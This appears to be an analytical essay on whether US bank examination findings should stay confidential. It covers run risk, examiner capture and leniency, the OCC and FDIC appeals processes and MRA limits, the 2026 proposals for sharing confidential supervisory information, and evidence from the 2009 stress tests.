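Whether this happens depends largely on who the depositors are. Federal insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank for each type of account, so most households have little reason to run. Companies that keep their payroll in a bank, wealthy individuals and other financial firms can have far more than that on deposit. If only $1.5 billion of the invented bank's deposits were uninsured and all of it left, the bank could cover the withdrawals with cash, without selling any loans. If depositors withdrew more, it might be able to borrow from the Federal Reserve against its loans instead of selling them. The danger is much greater at a bank with many large business accounts than at a small-town lender with insured savers.

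For a run to start, depositors would also have to treat the rating as a reason to withdraw their money immediately. Mehran and Spatt call the fear of runs "likely a myth." They cite two leaks of supervisory information, neither of which caused a run. The first, in October 2023, concerned regional banks. The second, in 2024, revealed that 11 of 22 large banks were rated 3 for operational risk and governance. This is weak evidence about publishing ratings bank by bank, because depositors could not tell from the count of 11 out of 22 which banks to leave.

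Silicon Valley Bank suffered a run even though its examinations were confidential. In *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), Mehran and Spatt suggest that outsiders might have raised the alarm if they had known more about the bank's investments and uninsured deposits sooner. But its bond losses were already in its published accounts, and most depositors stayed until March 2023. More disclosure might have led depositors to withdraw earlier and more slowly, or it might only have changed the date of the run.

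Pierre Chaigneau, an economist quoted in Smith School of Business' *Stress Tests*, thinks regulators should withhold findings about individual banks in good times, when depositors reasonably assume that most banks are sound. He thinks regulators should publish the findings in a crisis, to prevent a general panic. Berlin describes a model by Chaigneau and two colleagues in which depositors sometimes run on every bank because the regulator has revealed nothing.

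During the crisis in 2009, American regulators did publish the results of tests of whether the 19 largest banks could survive a continued severe recession. Prescott and Slivinski supported publication because the tests were meant to reassure investors, and they saw no conflict with keeping routine examinations private. Banks that fell short had to raise capital, which the government would supply if private investors would not. A bank with a low CAMELS rating gets no such promise. The economists Goldstein and Sapra, who surveyed the research on stress tests in 2013, favored publishing the results overall. But they warned that markets might overreact, and that traders might gather less information of their own, so supervisors would learn less from market prices.

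Thomas Hoenig, then vice chairman of the FDIC, proposed that large banks disclose examiners' significant findings, including concerns about weak controls, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC’s Hoenig Calls for Disclosure of Large Bank Exam Info* (2016). These banks matter most to the economy, but a run on them could also do the most damage.

### The bank's data and the examiner's conduct

An examination file contains data about the bank, such as the quality of its loans and the problems its managers have admitted. It also records the examiners' conduct, including what they noticed, how long they waited to act and whether a superior overruled them. A reason to hide the bank's data does not necessarily justify hiding the examiners' conduct.

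The argument about bank runs supports withholding damaging data about a bank that is still open. It supports withholding information about the examiners' conduct only when that information is hard to disclose without revealing the damaging data. If the FDIC announced that its examiners had waited 14 months to act on a named bank's reckless lending, depositors would learn about the lending too. The agency could avoid this by leaving out the bank's name, combining the figures for many banks or waiting until the danger had passed.

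Bankers' need for confidentiality is likewise a reason to protect what they volunteer. But a treasurer who admits to an examiner that he distrusts a model has no obvious interest in hiding the examiner's failure to follow up. His bank might prefer to keep that failure private, but for reasons unrelated to candor.

Only the claim that secrecy keeps examiners themselves frank directly supports hiding their conduct, and judges have not always found it persuasive. Pasquale and Vatsala Vescio, who were developing a supermarket and shopping center in Vermont, accused their bank of driving them into bankruptcy by repeatedly delaying a construction loan. They sought the bank's examination records to show what pressure it had been under. The district court held that the privilege existed, and the case returned to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Vermont, where the judge ordered the release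 of all 13 disputed Federal Reserve documents in *Merchants Bank v. Vescio (In Re Vescio)* (1997). He reasoned that formal reports to a board of directors were not part of the informal exchange that the privilege protects. He added that disclosure would not make examiners more timid because they already knew that a court might release what they wrote.

This was one bankruptcy judge's view, and he limited access to the parties, their lawyers and their experts. Mondaq reports that Judge Shira Scheindlin took the risk to candor more seriously in a suit against Bank of China over terrorist financing. She still ordered disclosure, partly because the records might show whether the bank had known of the OCC's criticisms. Her decision and the Vermont one concerned a bank's conduct. The appeals court's 1992 decision also allows judges to override the privilege to expose alleged government malfeasance,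 which is closer to the examiners' conduct.

In *Lundy v. Interfirst Corp* (1985), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the Comptroller of the Currency claimed no privilege over documents that a bank had submitted for its regular examination, but resisted handing over his office's own records. Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act does not distinguish between the two. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies government procedure, described the exemption as "an unusual level of protection" for banks and their regulators in *Application and Modification of Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act* (1995).

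According to the Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act, agencies have withheld records even of banks that no longer operate, to promote "frank cooperation" between bankers and officials. A closed bank cannot suffer a run, so only the candor argument can justify withholding its records, and that argument must weaken as the people involved retire. The OCC's 2026 proposal would allow the release of most records after 25 years, Consumer Finance Monitor reports. The agency expects this to help researchers and make it more accountable, with little risk to its current dealings with banks.

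A 25-year wait is too long to correct examiners who are still working. Although Prescott and Slivinski argue for secrecy, they suggest in a footnote auditing the supervisor after a bank fails. By then there is no bank left to protect from a run, and the auditors can report on the examiners without publishing everything bankers told the examiners in confidence. Such an audit would still miss examiners who were too lenient with a bank that happened to survive.

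## The case that private supervision makes examiners lenient

An examiner whose findings stay private may go easy on a bank because she hopes to work there, because she has come to see things as its managers do, or because criticism would expose her agency's own past mistakes. She may also go easy because her superiors want banks to lend more. Some of this leniency is capture, but some would happen even if the bank had no influence. Secrecy affects each cause differently.

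### Political support for leniency

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although scholars have associated the two ever since.

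Stigler's argument depends on who has enough at stake to act. Suppose a lenient rule is worth $3 million to each of ten banks and costs 20 million households $2 each. The households lose $40 million and the banks gain $30 million. But each bank can afford lobbyists and campaign donations, while a household would spend more than $2 worth of time finding out about the rule. He thought a politician who refused such favors would face well-funded opponents and get little thanks from voters who had barely noticed.

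In one example, he wrote that the FDIC had used its power over deposit insurance to cut the rate of new bank openings by 60%, protecting existing banks from competition. He also found that in the early 1930s, states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. He admitted that his tests on occupational licensing gave weaker results. A later essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the article's five main weaknesses.

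Stigler wrote about legislation and commissions, where anyone could look up a truck weight limit or an import quota. Leniency in bank supervision need not appear in any public document. The head of an agency can tell examiners to stop pursuing certain problems, or can demand more proof before approving an enforcement order. Tarullo calls this "stealth deregulation" because it weakens published rules without the public notice and comment needed to change them. Outsiders may hear of the general policy without knowing what it covers. In 2025, agency heads told examiners to concentrate on financial risks instead of process, but outsiders could not tell whether "process" included checking the models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements.

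Few people would object to lenient examiners. Most kinds of regulation set one group against another, such as polluters against their neighbors, but in good times hardly anyone wants banks to lend less. Borrowers want credit, and insured depositors have nothing to fear. Tarullo cites the guidance on commercial property lending that the agencies proposed in January 2006. Banks opposed it, and at a hearing that September members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm economic growth. Within a few years more than 500 banks had failed, many after heavy losses on commercial property.

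This does not quite fit Stigler's theory, in which a small industry exploits an inattentive public, because some of the pressure came from other groups. More recently, community groups opposed higher capital requirements for mortgages with small down payments, since poorer applicants would have got fewer loans. A supervisor who gives in to such pressure may be doing what much of the public wants at the time, even if the public blames her after a crisis.

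### Paying an examiner to find nothing

Stigler did not explain how a firm could influence the official who inspects it. In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published a model with a principal who sets the terms, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent for the principal but may collude with the agent. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; journal version 1991) applied this model to regulation, with Congress as the principal, the agency as the supervisor, and a regulated monopoly as the agent.

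The monopoly's costs may be high or low. If they are low, the monopoly wants Congress to believe they are high so that it can keep more money. The agency sometimes discovers the true costs and sometimes learns nothing. It needs proof to report a finding, so it cannot invent one, but it can hide one by reporting that it found nothing. The monopoly knows what the agency has found.

Bank examination is similar in these respects. An examiner discusses her findings with managers before she reports them, so the bank knows what it would gain if she left something out.

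Suppose that hiding a finding is worth 10 to the bank, and that any favor loses half its value on the way to the examiner. These figures are purely illustrative. Favors lose value because both sides risk legal penalties, because an official would rather have money than an expensive dinner, and because she may dislike betraying her public duty. If the bank spends 10, she therefore receives something worth only 5 to her. Now suppose that the public rewards an honest report with 4. The bank can spend 9 on a favor worth 4.5 to her, and both of them come out ahead. At a reward of 5 or more, the bank can no longer gain by outbidding the public:

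minimum reward = value of concealment ÷ cost of giving the examiner one unit of benefit = 10 ÷ 2 = 5.

The public can also make concealment less valuable. If it were worth only 4 to the bank, a reward of 2 would be enough. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress both rewards the agency for revealing that costs are low and weakens the incentives of firms that appear to have high costs, so that a low-cost firm gains less by posing as one of them. The public then pays higher prices than it would if collusion were impossible, even though no favors change hands in the model. An absence of bribery scandals would therefore not show that capture is harmless.

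Applied to banks, the model implies that examiners face the most temptation when much depends on one grade. A bank on the border between a composite rating of 2 and 3, with its well-managed status at stake, would offer more for a lenient grade than a bank safely inside either category. Regulators could lower the stakes by relying less on ratings and requiring more capital from every bank, but this would unfairly raise costs for safe banks.

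The favor need not be cash. Laffont and Tirole list four other ways for a firm to influence an agency:

- the hope of future jobs at the firm or its law firms;
- personal relationships with officials;
- holding back from public criticism of the agency; and
- support for politicians who have power over it.

J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense, warned that a military officer who was too tough on contractors could spoil his chances of a second career with them. The prospect of such a job can influence an officer even if no contractor makes him an offer. The economists De Chiara and Schwarz treat future jobs and hidden payments as distinct tools of influence because the two carry different information. Outsiders can see when an examiner goes to work for a bank, so job moves are among the few signs of possible capture that researchers can date.

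In this model, publishing examination reports could increase the temptation to conceal findings. Suppose that investors' reaction to a published finding would cost the bank a further 8. Concealment is then worth 18, and the bank can offer the examiner up to 9. If the bank gains nothing from an omission that comes to light, outsiders would have to expose more than 44% of omissions to bring the expected value of concealment below its original 10. That would be difficult because anything the examiner left out of her report would also be missing from the published version. A confidential audit of her working papers could catch omissions without provoking investors. Tirole's argument therefore supports checking examiners more clearly than it supports publishing ratings.

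The model also gives a reason to doubt that depositors or taxpayers could offset the banks' influence by organizing. The agency's only power is to hide information, so it can bargain with a group that gains from hiding it but has nothing to offer a group that wants the truth. This result depends on the assumption that Congress wants to serve the public, which Laffont and Tirole call an oversimplification. If Congress prefers not to hear bad news about banks, as the 2006 hearing suggests it sometimes does, it has little reason to reward an honest examiner.

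### Delay that protects the supervisor

A supervisor may have her own reasons to hide a bank's condition. During the 1980s many savings and loans, lenders that took deposits and mainly financed mortgages, became insolvent but stayed open. The economist Edward Kane, whose work Tarullo summarizes, blamed their supervisors' incentives. Closing an institution would make the supervisors look as though they had failed, and Kane thought they also wanted to protect their reputations until they could leave government for well-paid private work. Keeping insolvent institutions open let the losses grow, and taxpayers eventually paid more to protect insured depositors.

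Suppose a bank's debts exceed its assets by $50 million, and the gap grows by 20% a year. The official in charge will leave in two years. If she closes the bank now, the deposit insurance fund loses $50 million and she gets the blame. If she leaves it for her successor to close, the fund loses $72 million, but she protects her reputation.

This official's behavior is not capture, because the institution's influence does not cause it. The institution has offered her nothing, and she would behave the same way if she despised its managers. Kane did see outside influence at work in Congress, which pressed supervisors to keep savings and loans open and refused to authorize deposit insurance premiums that better reflected risk. He also accepted that supervisors may not have understood the danger until many institutions were badly weakened.

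This kind of delay depends on secrecy, because keeping the institution open would damage the official's reputation if the public knew it was insolvent. Deposit insurance also helps her, because insured depositors have little reason to investigate.

Tarullo finds Kane's theory too broad. It does not distinguish the heads of agencies, who know that their terms will end, from career examiners, who may never want a private job and cannot overrule their superiors. It also explains delay in closing a failing bank better than leniency towards one that looks healthy. Congress has since changed the incentives by requiring agencies to take specified measures as a bank's capital falls and ordering inspectors general to review costly failures. An examiner who ignores early warnings may now see her mistake described in a public report. Kane's theory still applies to agency heads with discretion over a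 bank that is close to failing, but it applies less to daily examination.

### Influence without a reward

Examiners might also favor a bank without expecting to gain anything. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013), by the law professor James Kwak, argues that an industry can win favorable policies through its social relationships with regulators and its higher status, as well as through bribes or useful information.

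Suppose the examiner in the earlier example, who doubts a bank's interest-rate model, belongs to a dedicated team and has worked in the bank's offices for three years. The treasurer has a doctorate, earns ten times her salary and has always been courteous to her. He tells her that every competent treasurer makes the same assumption about deposits. She is inclined to believe him, partly because of who he is, and pressing the point would mean telling someone she often has lunch with that he does not understand his job. She records a supervisory observation instead of an MRA, and she would sincerely deny that anyone had influenced her.

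Confidentiality limits who might change an examiner's mind. If she has doubts about a bank's model, she cannot freely share them or the model with a university economist or the treasurer of a rival bank. Outside the banking agencies, she can most easily discuss it with the people who built it. Her colleagues can still challenge her, but if they have also examined the bank for years, they may share her view. No outside expert will later read the file and ask why she accepted one of the model's assumptions.

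It is very hard to show that this has happened. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, a 2013 blog post about the chapter, Kwak recalled that the difficult part was separating cultural capture from ideology. An examiner who arrived at the bank already convinced that bankers manage risk well might make the same lenient decision on her first day. An examiner might also defer to the treasurer because he knows more than she does. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak conceded that regulatory decisions always have several possible causes and that data on regulators' social lives are scarce. He has also told ProMarket that he thinks cultural capture has become less common.

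Conversations between examiners and bankers would be better evidence than lists of who knows whom, but the public almost never hears them. The recordings from the New York Fed's team at Goldman Sachs, released in 2014, are an exception.

### Visible severity and invisible leniency

An examiner may have reason to be lenient even if she has no ambitions and no friends at the bank. Tarullo points out that a bank notices at once when an examiner is too severe, but nobody outside can see when she is too lenient. An aggrieved bank can complain to her superiors, go to court or enlist a friendly member of Congress. If she misses a flaw in a bank's risk model, the people who may eventually bear the losses do not know there is anything to complain about.

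The harm from lenient supervision also appears late. People who live near a factory may soon notice that environmental inspectors have become lax, and workers can see some of the hazards that a safety inspector overlooks. But a bank's faulty risk model may do no harm until property prices fall years later, and by then the examiner may have moved on.

Suppose a group of examiners makes 20 mistakes in a year, ten too harsh and ten too lenient. Banks complain about eight of the harsh ones. Only one of the lenient ones is ever discovered, five years later. Even if everyone involved is acting in good faith, the examiners' superiors hear eight complaints and conclude that the group is too strict. If they tell it to criticize banks less, it will make fewer harsh mistakes and more lenient ones, although the two were equally common to begin with.

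Senior officials, unlike the public, can read the confidential files, but the files omit problems that the examiner missed, and much of what she knows comes from conversations that a superior cannot reconstruct. Tarullo adds that some examiners who disagree with an instruction have weakened or even ignored it while reporting that they had complied.

Making supervisory files public would not remove the asymmetry entirely, because people who can see a problem may still have no reason to report it. Bank analysts knew about Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses but had no particular motive to press regulators to act.

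Inspectors general should discourage leniency, since their reviews blame examiners for it. Tarullo has asked many supervisors over the years whether they fear such a review. They generally replied that any one bank will probably not fail, but an examiner who departs from her leaders' priorities can damage her career immediately. Tarullo calls this evidence unscientific. It also suggests that the direction of the bias depends on the leaders. If they wanted strictness and did not yield to complaints, the same career concerns could make examiners stricter.

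### What each explanation predicts

These explanations all predict lenient examiners, but they differ about which banks benefit, when, and what would make the examiners stricter.

| Explanation | Where leniency should be greatest | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Political pressure | Across many banks at once, especially in good times | A banking crisis, or more independence from politicians |
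| Future jobs (material capture) | At likely employers, shortly before an examiner leaves | A ban on working for banks she has examined |
| Protecting a reputation (forbearance) | At banks close to failure, late in an official's term | Rules that force action when capital falls |
| Cultural capture | At prestigious banks, growing with an examiner's time there | Moving her to another bank |
| One-sided complaints | On problems that take years to cause losses | Independent checks for problems that examiners missed |

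Material and cultural capture are the easiest to confuse, because both involve close contact with the bank. If future jobs are the cause, an examiner who spends a year at a bank and then takes a job there should become more lenient as her move approaches, while one who spends eight years at the bank and then retires should not. If cultural capture is the cause, the second examiner should gradually become more lenient, and the first should change little. A law barring examiners from joining banks they had supervised should immediately make examiners who want those jobs stricter, but it should not affect an examiner who simply admires the bank's managers.

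Either pattern could have an innocent explanation. Well-run banks may grow faster and hire more people, so good ratings could precede job moves without any favoritism. An examiner's grades may also rise over eight years because she persuaded the bank to fix its problems or came to understand practices that once worried her. Researchers therefore need another measure of the same bank, such as a second examiner's grade or the bank's later losses. If an examiner was too lenient, the bank should later lose more than other banks with the same rating.

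Not finding these patterns would also be hard to interpret. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the public can prevent collusion completely by rewarding honest reports well enough. Researchers would then find no link between job moves and leniency, even though cutting the rewards would produce one.

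## The case that private supervision makes examiners unaccountable to banks

Many bankers think examiners are too demanding. They complain that banks have little choice but to obey demands that appear in no law or regulation. Because the demands are CSI, a bank cannot protest them in public or find out whether its competitors face the same ones. The officials who ran the OCC and the FDIC in 2025 and 2026 largely agreed. They limited what examiners may formally criticize, set out to change who hears banks' appeals, and proposed letting banks show CSI to more people.

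### Demands that no rule contains

To impose a requirement on every bank, an agency normally has to publish a draft rule, consider public comments and be ready to defend the final version in court. An examiner can impose the same requirement on one bank by writing a matter requiring attention (MRA). American Action Forum, a think tank, describes MRAs as informal communications that often work as "de facto mandates." The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine complains in *FDIC Finalizes (Again) Its Independent Office of Supervisory Appeals* (2026) that examiners have enforced "secret law" and their own opinions.

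A bank could in theory refuse an examiner's informal demand. If the agency then sought a formal order, the bank could contest it in an administrative hearing. But under the 1996 rating text, examiners can respond to the refusal by lowering the bank's Management grade, which may prevent it from expanding. Banks therefore have less legal protection against the informal pressure that examiners use every day than against formal orders.

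Secrecy makes inconsistent treatment hard to challenge. Imagine two banks that use the same software to screen loan applications. Examiners issue the first bank a matter requiring attention (MRA) telling it to pay an outside firm $400,000 a year to test the software, which no regulation requires. They ask nothing of the second. The first bank's chief executive would have a strong complaint if she knew this, but the two banks are not allowed to tell each other what their examiners said. The agency could discover the difference by reviewing the same practice at both banks, but she cannot make it do so.

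Banks can also have difficulty getting advice. Under the FDIC's current rule, which is the strictest, a bank needs the agency's approval, with few exceptions, before it shows confidential findings to anyone except its directors, officers and employees. A bank that wants an outside lawyer's help disputing a finding must therefore first ask permission from the agency that made it. According to the FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026), the agency received about 2,900 requests to share confidential information in the past ten years, and approval can take up to two weeks on average. National banks may already consult lawyers and auditors without asking the OCC.

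It is hard to know how often examiners make unreasonable demands. The law firm Winthrop & Weinstine (2026) reports that banks and trade groups have complained for several years about inconsistent findings and expectations unrelated to financial risk or clear violations of law. One commenter told the OCC and the FDIC that a high percentage of findings concern nonfinancial risks. Even an exact count of those findings would not show how many were unreasonable, because a finding about a bank's controls may be trivial or may be the first sign of failure, and outsiders cannot read the findings to tell which.

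The agencies' defense has the same weakness. Some commenters argued that poor policies and procedures can give early warning of financial trouble. The OCC and the FDIC replied that the commenters had not demonstrated this link and that it was inconsistent with the agencies' supervisory experience. But the records of that experience are confidential, so the commenters could not use them to prove their claim or check the agencies' reply.

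### How appeals work and how seldom they succeed

In 1993 the OCC created a process for appealing examination findings, and a year later Congress required all the federal banking agencies to have one. The official who hears an appeal must not report, even indirectly, to the official who made the decision being appealed. The agencies must also protect banks from retaliation by examiners.

At the OCC, a bank may appeal ratings, MRAs, the grades examiners give to individual loans, and most other final conclusions. It may not use this process to appeal a formal enforcement order or a decision to close it. The bank's president or chief executive must file the appeal within 60 days, with the board's approval, and explain which supervisory standards the examiners misapplied. The bank can choose between two officials:

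- the deputy comptroller responsible for the division that made the finding, unless that person took part in it; or
- the ombudsman, who works outside the supervision divisions and reports directly to the Comptroller.

The deputy comptroller or the ombudsman should normally decide an appeal within 45 days. A bank that loses before the deputy comptroller can then appeal to the ombudsman. The bank generally has to comply with the finding while its appeal is pending. The ombudsman asks the bank about retaliation 60 days after the decision and again 60 days after the bank's next examination ends.

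Banks seldom use the appeals process. According to the OCC's *Bank Appeals Process* (2026), the agency supervised 1,040 institutions in 2024, and the ombudsman received 11 appeals, upholding the examiners in ten and splitting the decision in the other. Banks also lost all 12 appeals they brought between 2017 and 2024 against the OCC's decisions to refer suspected lending discrimination to other departments. They did somewhat better when they appealed the grades that the agencies jointly give to large loans shared by several banks. They brought 30 such appeals from 2021 to 2024, and the first panel to hear them upheld about 80% of the grades.

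The OCC suspects that banks avoid appeals because they expect to lose and fear damaging their relationship with examiners. It blames its own guidance, which never specified whether the person hearing an appeal should defer to the examiners.

The figures are consistent with that explanation but do not prove it. Most appeals should also fail if examiners are usually right, or if they correct their worst mistakes in informal discussions first. The better results on shared loans could mean that a panel drawn from several agencies is more independent than an ombudsman. But a dispute about one loan is also narrower than one about how well a bank is managed, so examiners' mistakes may be easier to show.

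The FDIC has adopted a final rule that moves its appeals to a new Office of Supervisory Appeals. Three-member panels will hear them, and no member may currently work for the FDIC or a bank. At least one member must have experience in bank supervision, and at least one must have worked in the industry. The bank must show that the finding was wrong. A panel must meet within 90 days of receiving an appeal and decide within another 45, and the FDIC will publish its decisions with confidential details removed. The new process starts only when the FDIC announces that the office is operating.

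In February 2026 the OCC proposed an appeals board made up of its chief national bank examiner and two outsiders. The board would review each finding without deferring to the examiners. The American Bankers Association called independent appeals a crucial backstop for fair supervision, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA supports proposed reforms to OCC appeals process* (2026). But the OCC acknowledged that the board might overturn correct findings, because examiners often know more about the technical question than the board would. The OCC does not appear to have issued a final rule.

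The proposed terms of office might also encourage leniency. The two outsiders would serve for one year and could not be reappointed, so that they would not feel pressure to side with the OCC. But they would soon need other work, and some would presumably look for it at banks or their law firms, which could make them more dependent on the industry.

### The new limits on MRAs

The complaint about hidden demands led most directly to the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2025), a proposal published on October 30, 2025. The agencies adopted it on August 27, 2026, and the final rule now limits matters requiring attention (MRAs). According to the law firm Orrick's memo *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), the rule's definition of an unsafe or unsound practice is consistent with the proposed one. The agencies did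 clarify that the rule covers only the institutions they supervise.

Congress let the agencies act against "unsafe or unsound" practices without defining the phrase. Some courts relied on a description that John Horne, then the chief federal regulator of savings and loans, gave Congress in 1966. He described such practices as imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences" would be abnormal risk, loss or damage. A gamble with a one-in-five chance of ruining a bank fits that description. It may not meet the new rule's requirement that future harm be "likely," although the agencies could still act if the gamble was likely to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

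The rule also forbids examiners to treat a supervisory observation like an MRA. A bank can therefore now argue on appeal that an examiner's criticism does not meet the published test for an MRA, or that the examiner is enforcing a mere suggestion.

The agencies received 36 comments on the proposal. Opponents warned that banks would neglect their controls to improve their financial results, and that examiners would be slower to act on new dangers. One opponent cited the 2008 crisis, when written rules had not kept up with banks' products. The agencies replied that examiners could still issue an MRA over weak procedures if the weakness met the test.

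The rule forbids examiners from issuing an MRA without sufficient grounds, but it does not require them to issue one when the grounds exist. A bank can therefore use the rule to challenge an unjustified MRA, but nobody can use it to challenge an examiner's failure to issue a justified one.

### Who could see confidential information under the 2026 proposals

The FDIC's board approved a proposal to relax its disclosure rules on June 25, 2026, and the OCC followed on August 3. Both proposals would let a bank share CSI with certain recipients without approval if it has a suitable business or supervisory reason.

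| Recipient | FDIC proposal | OCC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Companies under common ownership with the bank | Yes | Yes |
| Outside lawyers, auditors and other service providers | Yes, with a confidentiality agreement | Yes, if they are incorporated in the United States, need the information, have a contract and accept OCC enforcement |
| An owner of more than half the voting shares | Yes, with a confidentiality agreement | Not yet; the OCC is considering it |
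| A future senior executive | After a job offer | During interviews, one candidate at a time, with the board's approval |
| A possible merger partner | Up to three insured institutions in five years, with no limit after a merger agreement | Up to three for each planned deal |
| Nonprofit organizations, including trade associations | Not yet; the FDIC asked for comments | Yes, to combine anonymized data from several banks |

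None of these recipients could publish a named bank's findings. The OCC's proposal (2026) would allow only private sharing with the listed recipients, although ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that it would let banks "publicly share" CSI. The proposal would permit the publication of statistics and anonymized anecdotes that do not reveal anyone's affairs, even indirectly. A banker might therefore be able to describe an unreasonable demand in public, as long as nobody could work out which bank received it.

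A bank would have to send the OCC a copy of what it wanted to share with the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, and the OCC would have 15 days to object. For any other federal agency, the OCC would have 30 days, and the agency would have to demand the information and agree in writing to keep it confidential.

Both proposals would loosen secrecy after 25 years. The FDIC would let a bank disclose old information itself, unless the agency objected or another law, such as a privacy law, forbade it. The OCC would generally stop withholding old records from people who requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, though it could still refuse for good cause. Only the OCC's proposal would give a historian a way to get the records without the bank's help.

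The OCC has also proposed deleting its rule's reference to criminal penalties for unauthorized disclosure, because it thinks the reference deters banks from sharing information lawfully. The agency could still refer a case to the Justice Department but would expect to do so only in extraordinary circumstances. The FDIC proposed no such change, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's memo *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026).

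The proposals may help banks less than their supporters expect. The FDIC estimates that its changes would eliminate only about 69 requests a year, saving banks at least $19,807 in total. Larger benefits would have to come from avoiding delay and from conversations that banks do not now bother to seek permission for. Simpson Thacher warns that the OCC's version could make it harder for banks to hire lawyers, auditors and consultants, who would have to accept OCC regulation and enforcement as if the bank were doing the work itself.

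Most banks would still be unable to compare directly how examiners treat them. The OCC is considering letting one bank share confidential supervisory information with another to identify good practices or hold the government accountable. But it worries that banks would press each other for information and become less open with examiners as a result.

Community banks had lobbied for the FDIC's changes, according to their trade group, ICBA (2026). State banking regulators asked the FDIC for safeguards. Their association, CSBS (2026), explained that a bank might mistake a state agency's confidential information for the FDIC's and share it by accident. The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2026) moved its comment deadline to October 5, the same day as the OCC's, and both agencies' changes remain proposals.

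### Whose complaints these changes answer

Banks already have ways to complain that the public lacks. Under the OCC's appeals proposal, members of the public could not appeal a finding, and a bank generally could not appeal a finding about a competitor. A depositor who suspected that examiners had been too lenient with her bank would have no way to appeal and no finding to cite. Because the examined bank is generally the only party that can appeal, and it is unlikely to appeal a grade for being too generous, more successful appeals would correct overly harsh findings but not overly lenient ones.

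Wider sharing has a similar limit. Affiliates, lawyers and merger partners would learn what examiners had told the bank but would have to keep it secret. Nonprofits could publish combined figures, which might reveal inconsistent or excessive demands. But each bank would choose whether to share its file with researchers, and a bank that had escaped criticism would have little reason to.

Sharing CSI with merger partners, like publishing it, could also give a bank more reason to talk an examiner out of writing an MRA. The OCC would require a buyer to promise not to mention CSI in its agreement with the bank, so the two could not make the deal depend on a better rating. But the buyer could still read the MRA and lower its offer.

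### Harsh on small matters, lenient on large ones

Bankers who find examiners petty and critics who find them weak may be describing the same examiners. Suppose an examiner tells a bank to rewrite a policy manual, which will cost $60,000. An appeal would cost $150,000 in legal fees and managers' time and might annoy her, so the bank complies even if the rewrite is pointless. She then tells it to reduce the risk in its bond portfolio, which would mean selling bonds at a loss of $90 million. The bank can now easily justify spending $2 million on lawyers, consultants and meetings with her superiors.

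An examiner can show that a page is missing from a bank's manual more easily than she can show that the bank holds dangerous bonds. Whether the bonds are dangerous depends on future interest rates and depositors' behavior, and the bank's specialists may know more about both than she does. Criticizing the manual may also be safer for her career, because a file full of minor findings makes her look diligent and causes few arguments. Secrecy helps sustain both her focus on the manual and her neglect of the bonds, because other banks cannot point out that the manual is unnecessary and outside experts cannot point out that the bonds are dangerous.

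If this explanation is right, better appeals would do little to reduce petty demands, because complying would often still cost less than appealing. Better appeals would matter more in disputes like the one over the bonds, where the bank already has the resources to resist. The limits on MRAs address petty demands more directly, since a missing page rarely threatens a bank with material harm.

It is less certain whether those limits will also make examiners firmer about large risks. The OCC and the FDIC argue that the 2023 bank failures showed the need to concentrate on material financial risks. That focus should help if examiners overlooked such risks because they were busy with paperwork, but much less if they saw the risks and deferred to the bank or could not persuade their superiors. The examiner with the bond problem now also has to show that material harm is reasonably foreseeable,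 which is harder before interest rates rise than after.

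## What happens when supervisory findings are published

Supervisors already publish some of their conclusions about American banks. In 1989 Congress required them to publish formal enforcement orders, and since 2009 they have published the results of stress tests, which estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. Researchers have used both to study whether investors learn anything, whether depositors run and whether supervisors act differently. Supervisors have never routinely published examination reports on open banks, so this evidence bears only indirectly on what would happen if they did.

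### The 2009 stress test

In February 2009, during the financial crisis, the government announced a test of the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held about two-thirds of the country's bank assets. Each company estimated its losses and profits over two years if house prices fell another 22% and unemployment rose to 8.9%. Supervisors challenged and adjusted the estimates, then compared the capital each company would have left with the amount they wanted it to hold. They published the shortfalls on May 7. Ten of the 19 companies needed a total of $75 billion, with shortfalls ranging from $0.6 billion to $33.9 billion.

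Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, studied whether the stress test gave investors new information. They explain their method in an earlier version, *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (2010). They measured how each bank's shares had moved with the financial sector in the year to June 2007, before the crisis, and then looked for unusual movements in the three days around each major announcement about the test. The results should have been a complete surprise if outsiders could see nothing of a bank's condition, and should have had no effect if they could see everything.

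In late February the Treasury explained how it would supply capital to banks that fell short, and Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve chairman, indicated that the government would not use the test to nationalize banks. Shares in the banks that later proved to have shortfalls rose sharply, while shares in the other tested banks barely moved. Investors had therefore largely worked out which banks were weak ten weeks before the government told them.

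Investors had not worked out how weak the banks with shortfalls were. Shares in those banks rose again when the results came out, probably because analysts had expected a total shortfall of $100 billion to $200 billion. To allow for these expectations, the three economists assumed that investors expected larger shortfalls at banks whose shares had jumped more in February. After this adjustment, banks with larger shortfalls had worse returns in May. Without it, the published figures explained almost none of the differences in returns between banks.

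The result is based on 18 banks, because one of the 19 had no publicly traded shares, and on an indirect measure of what investors expected. Other researchers have found no effect of the 2009 results on share prices, and only small effects in some later years. Guerrieri and Modugno (2021), economists at the Federal Reserve, compared the reactions of different asset prices to later tests. They concluded that investors valued the results as evidence of banks' resilience, as well as of future dividends and share buybacks.

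No run followed the 2009 stress test results, but the promise of government capital may explain that. The episode is also a poor test of the candor argument, because supervisors could compare 19 banks' estimates, made at the same time and on the same assumptions, and challenge any that looked too good. An examiner visiting one bank usually has no such comparison and depends more on what its managers volunteer.

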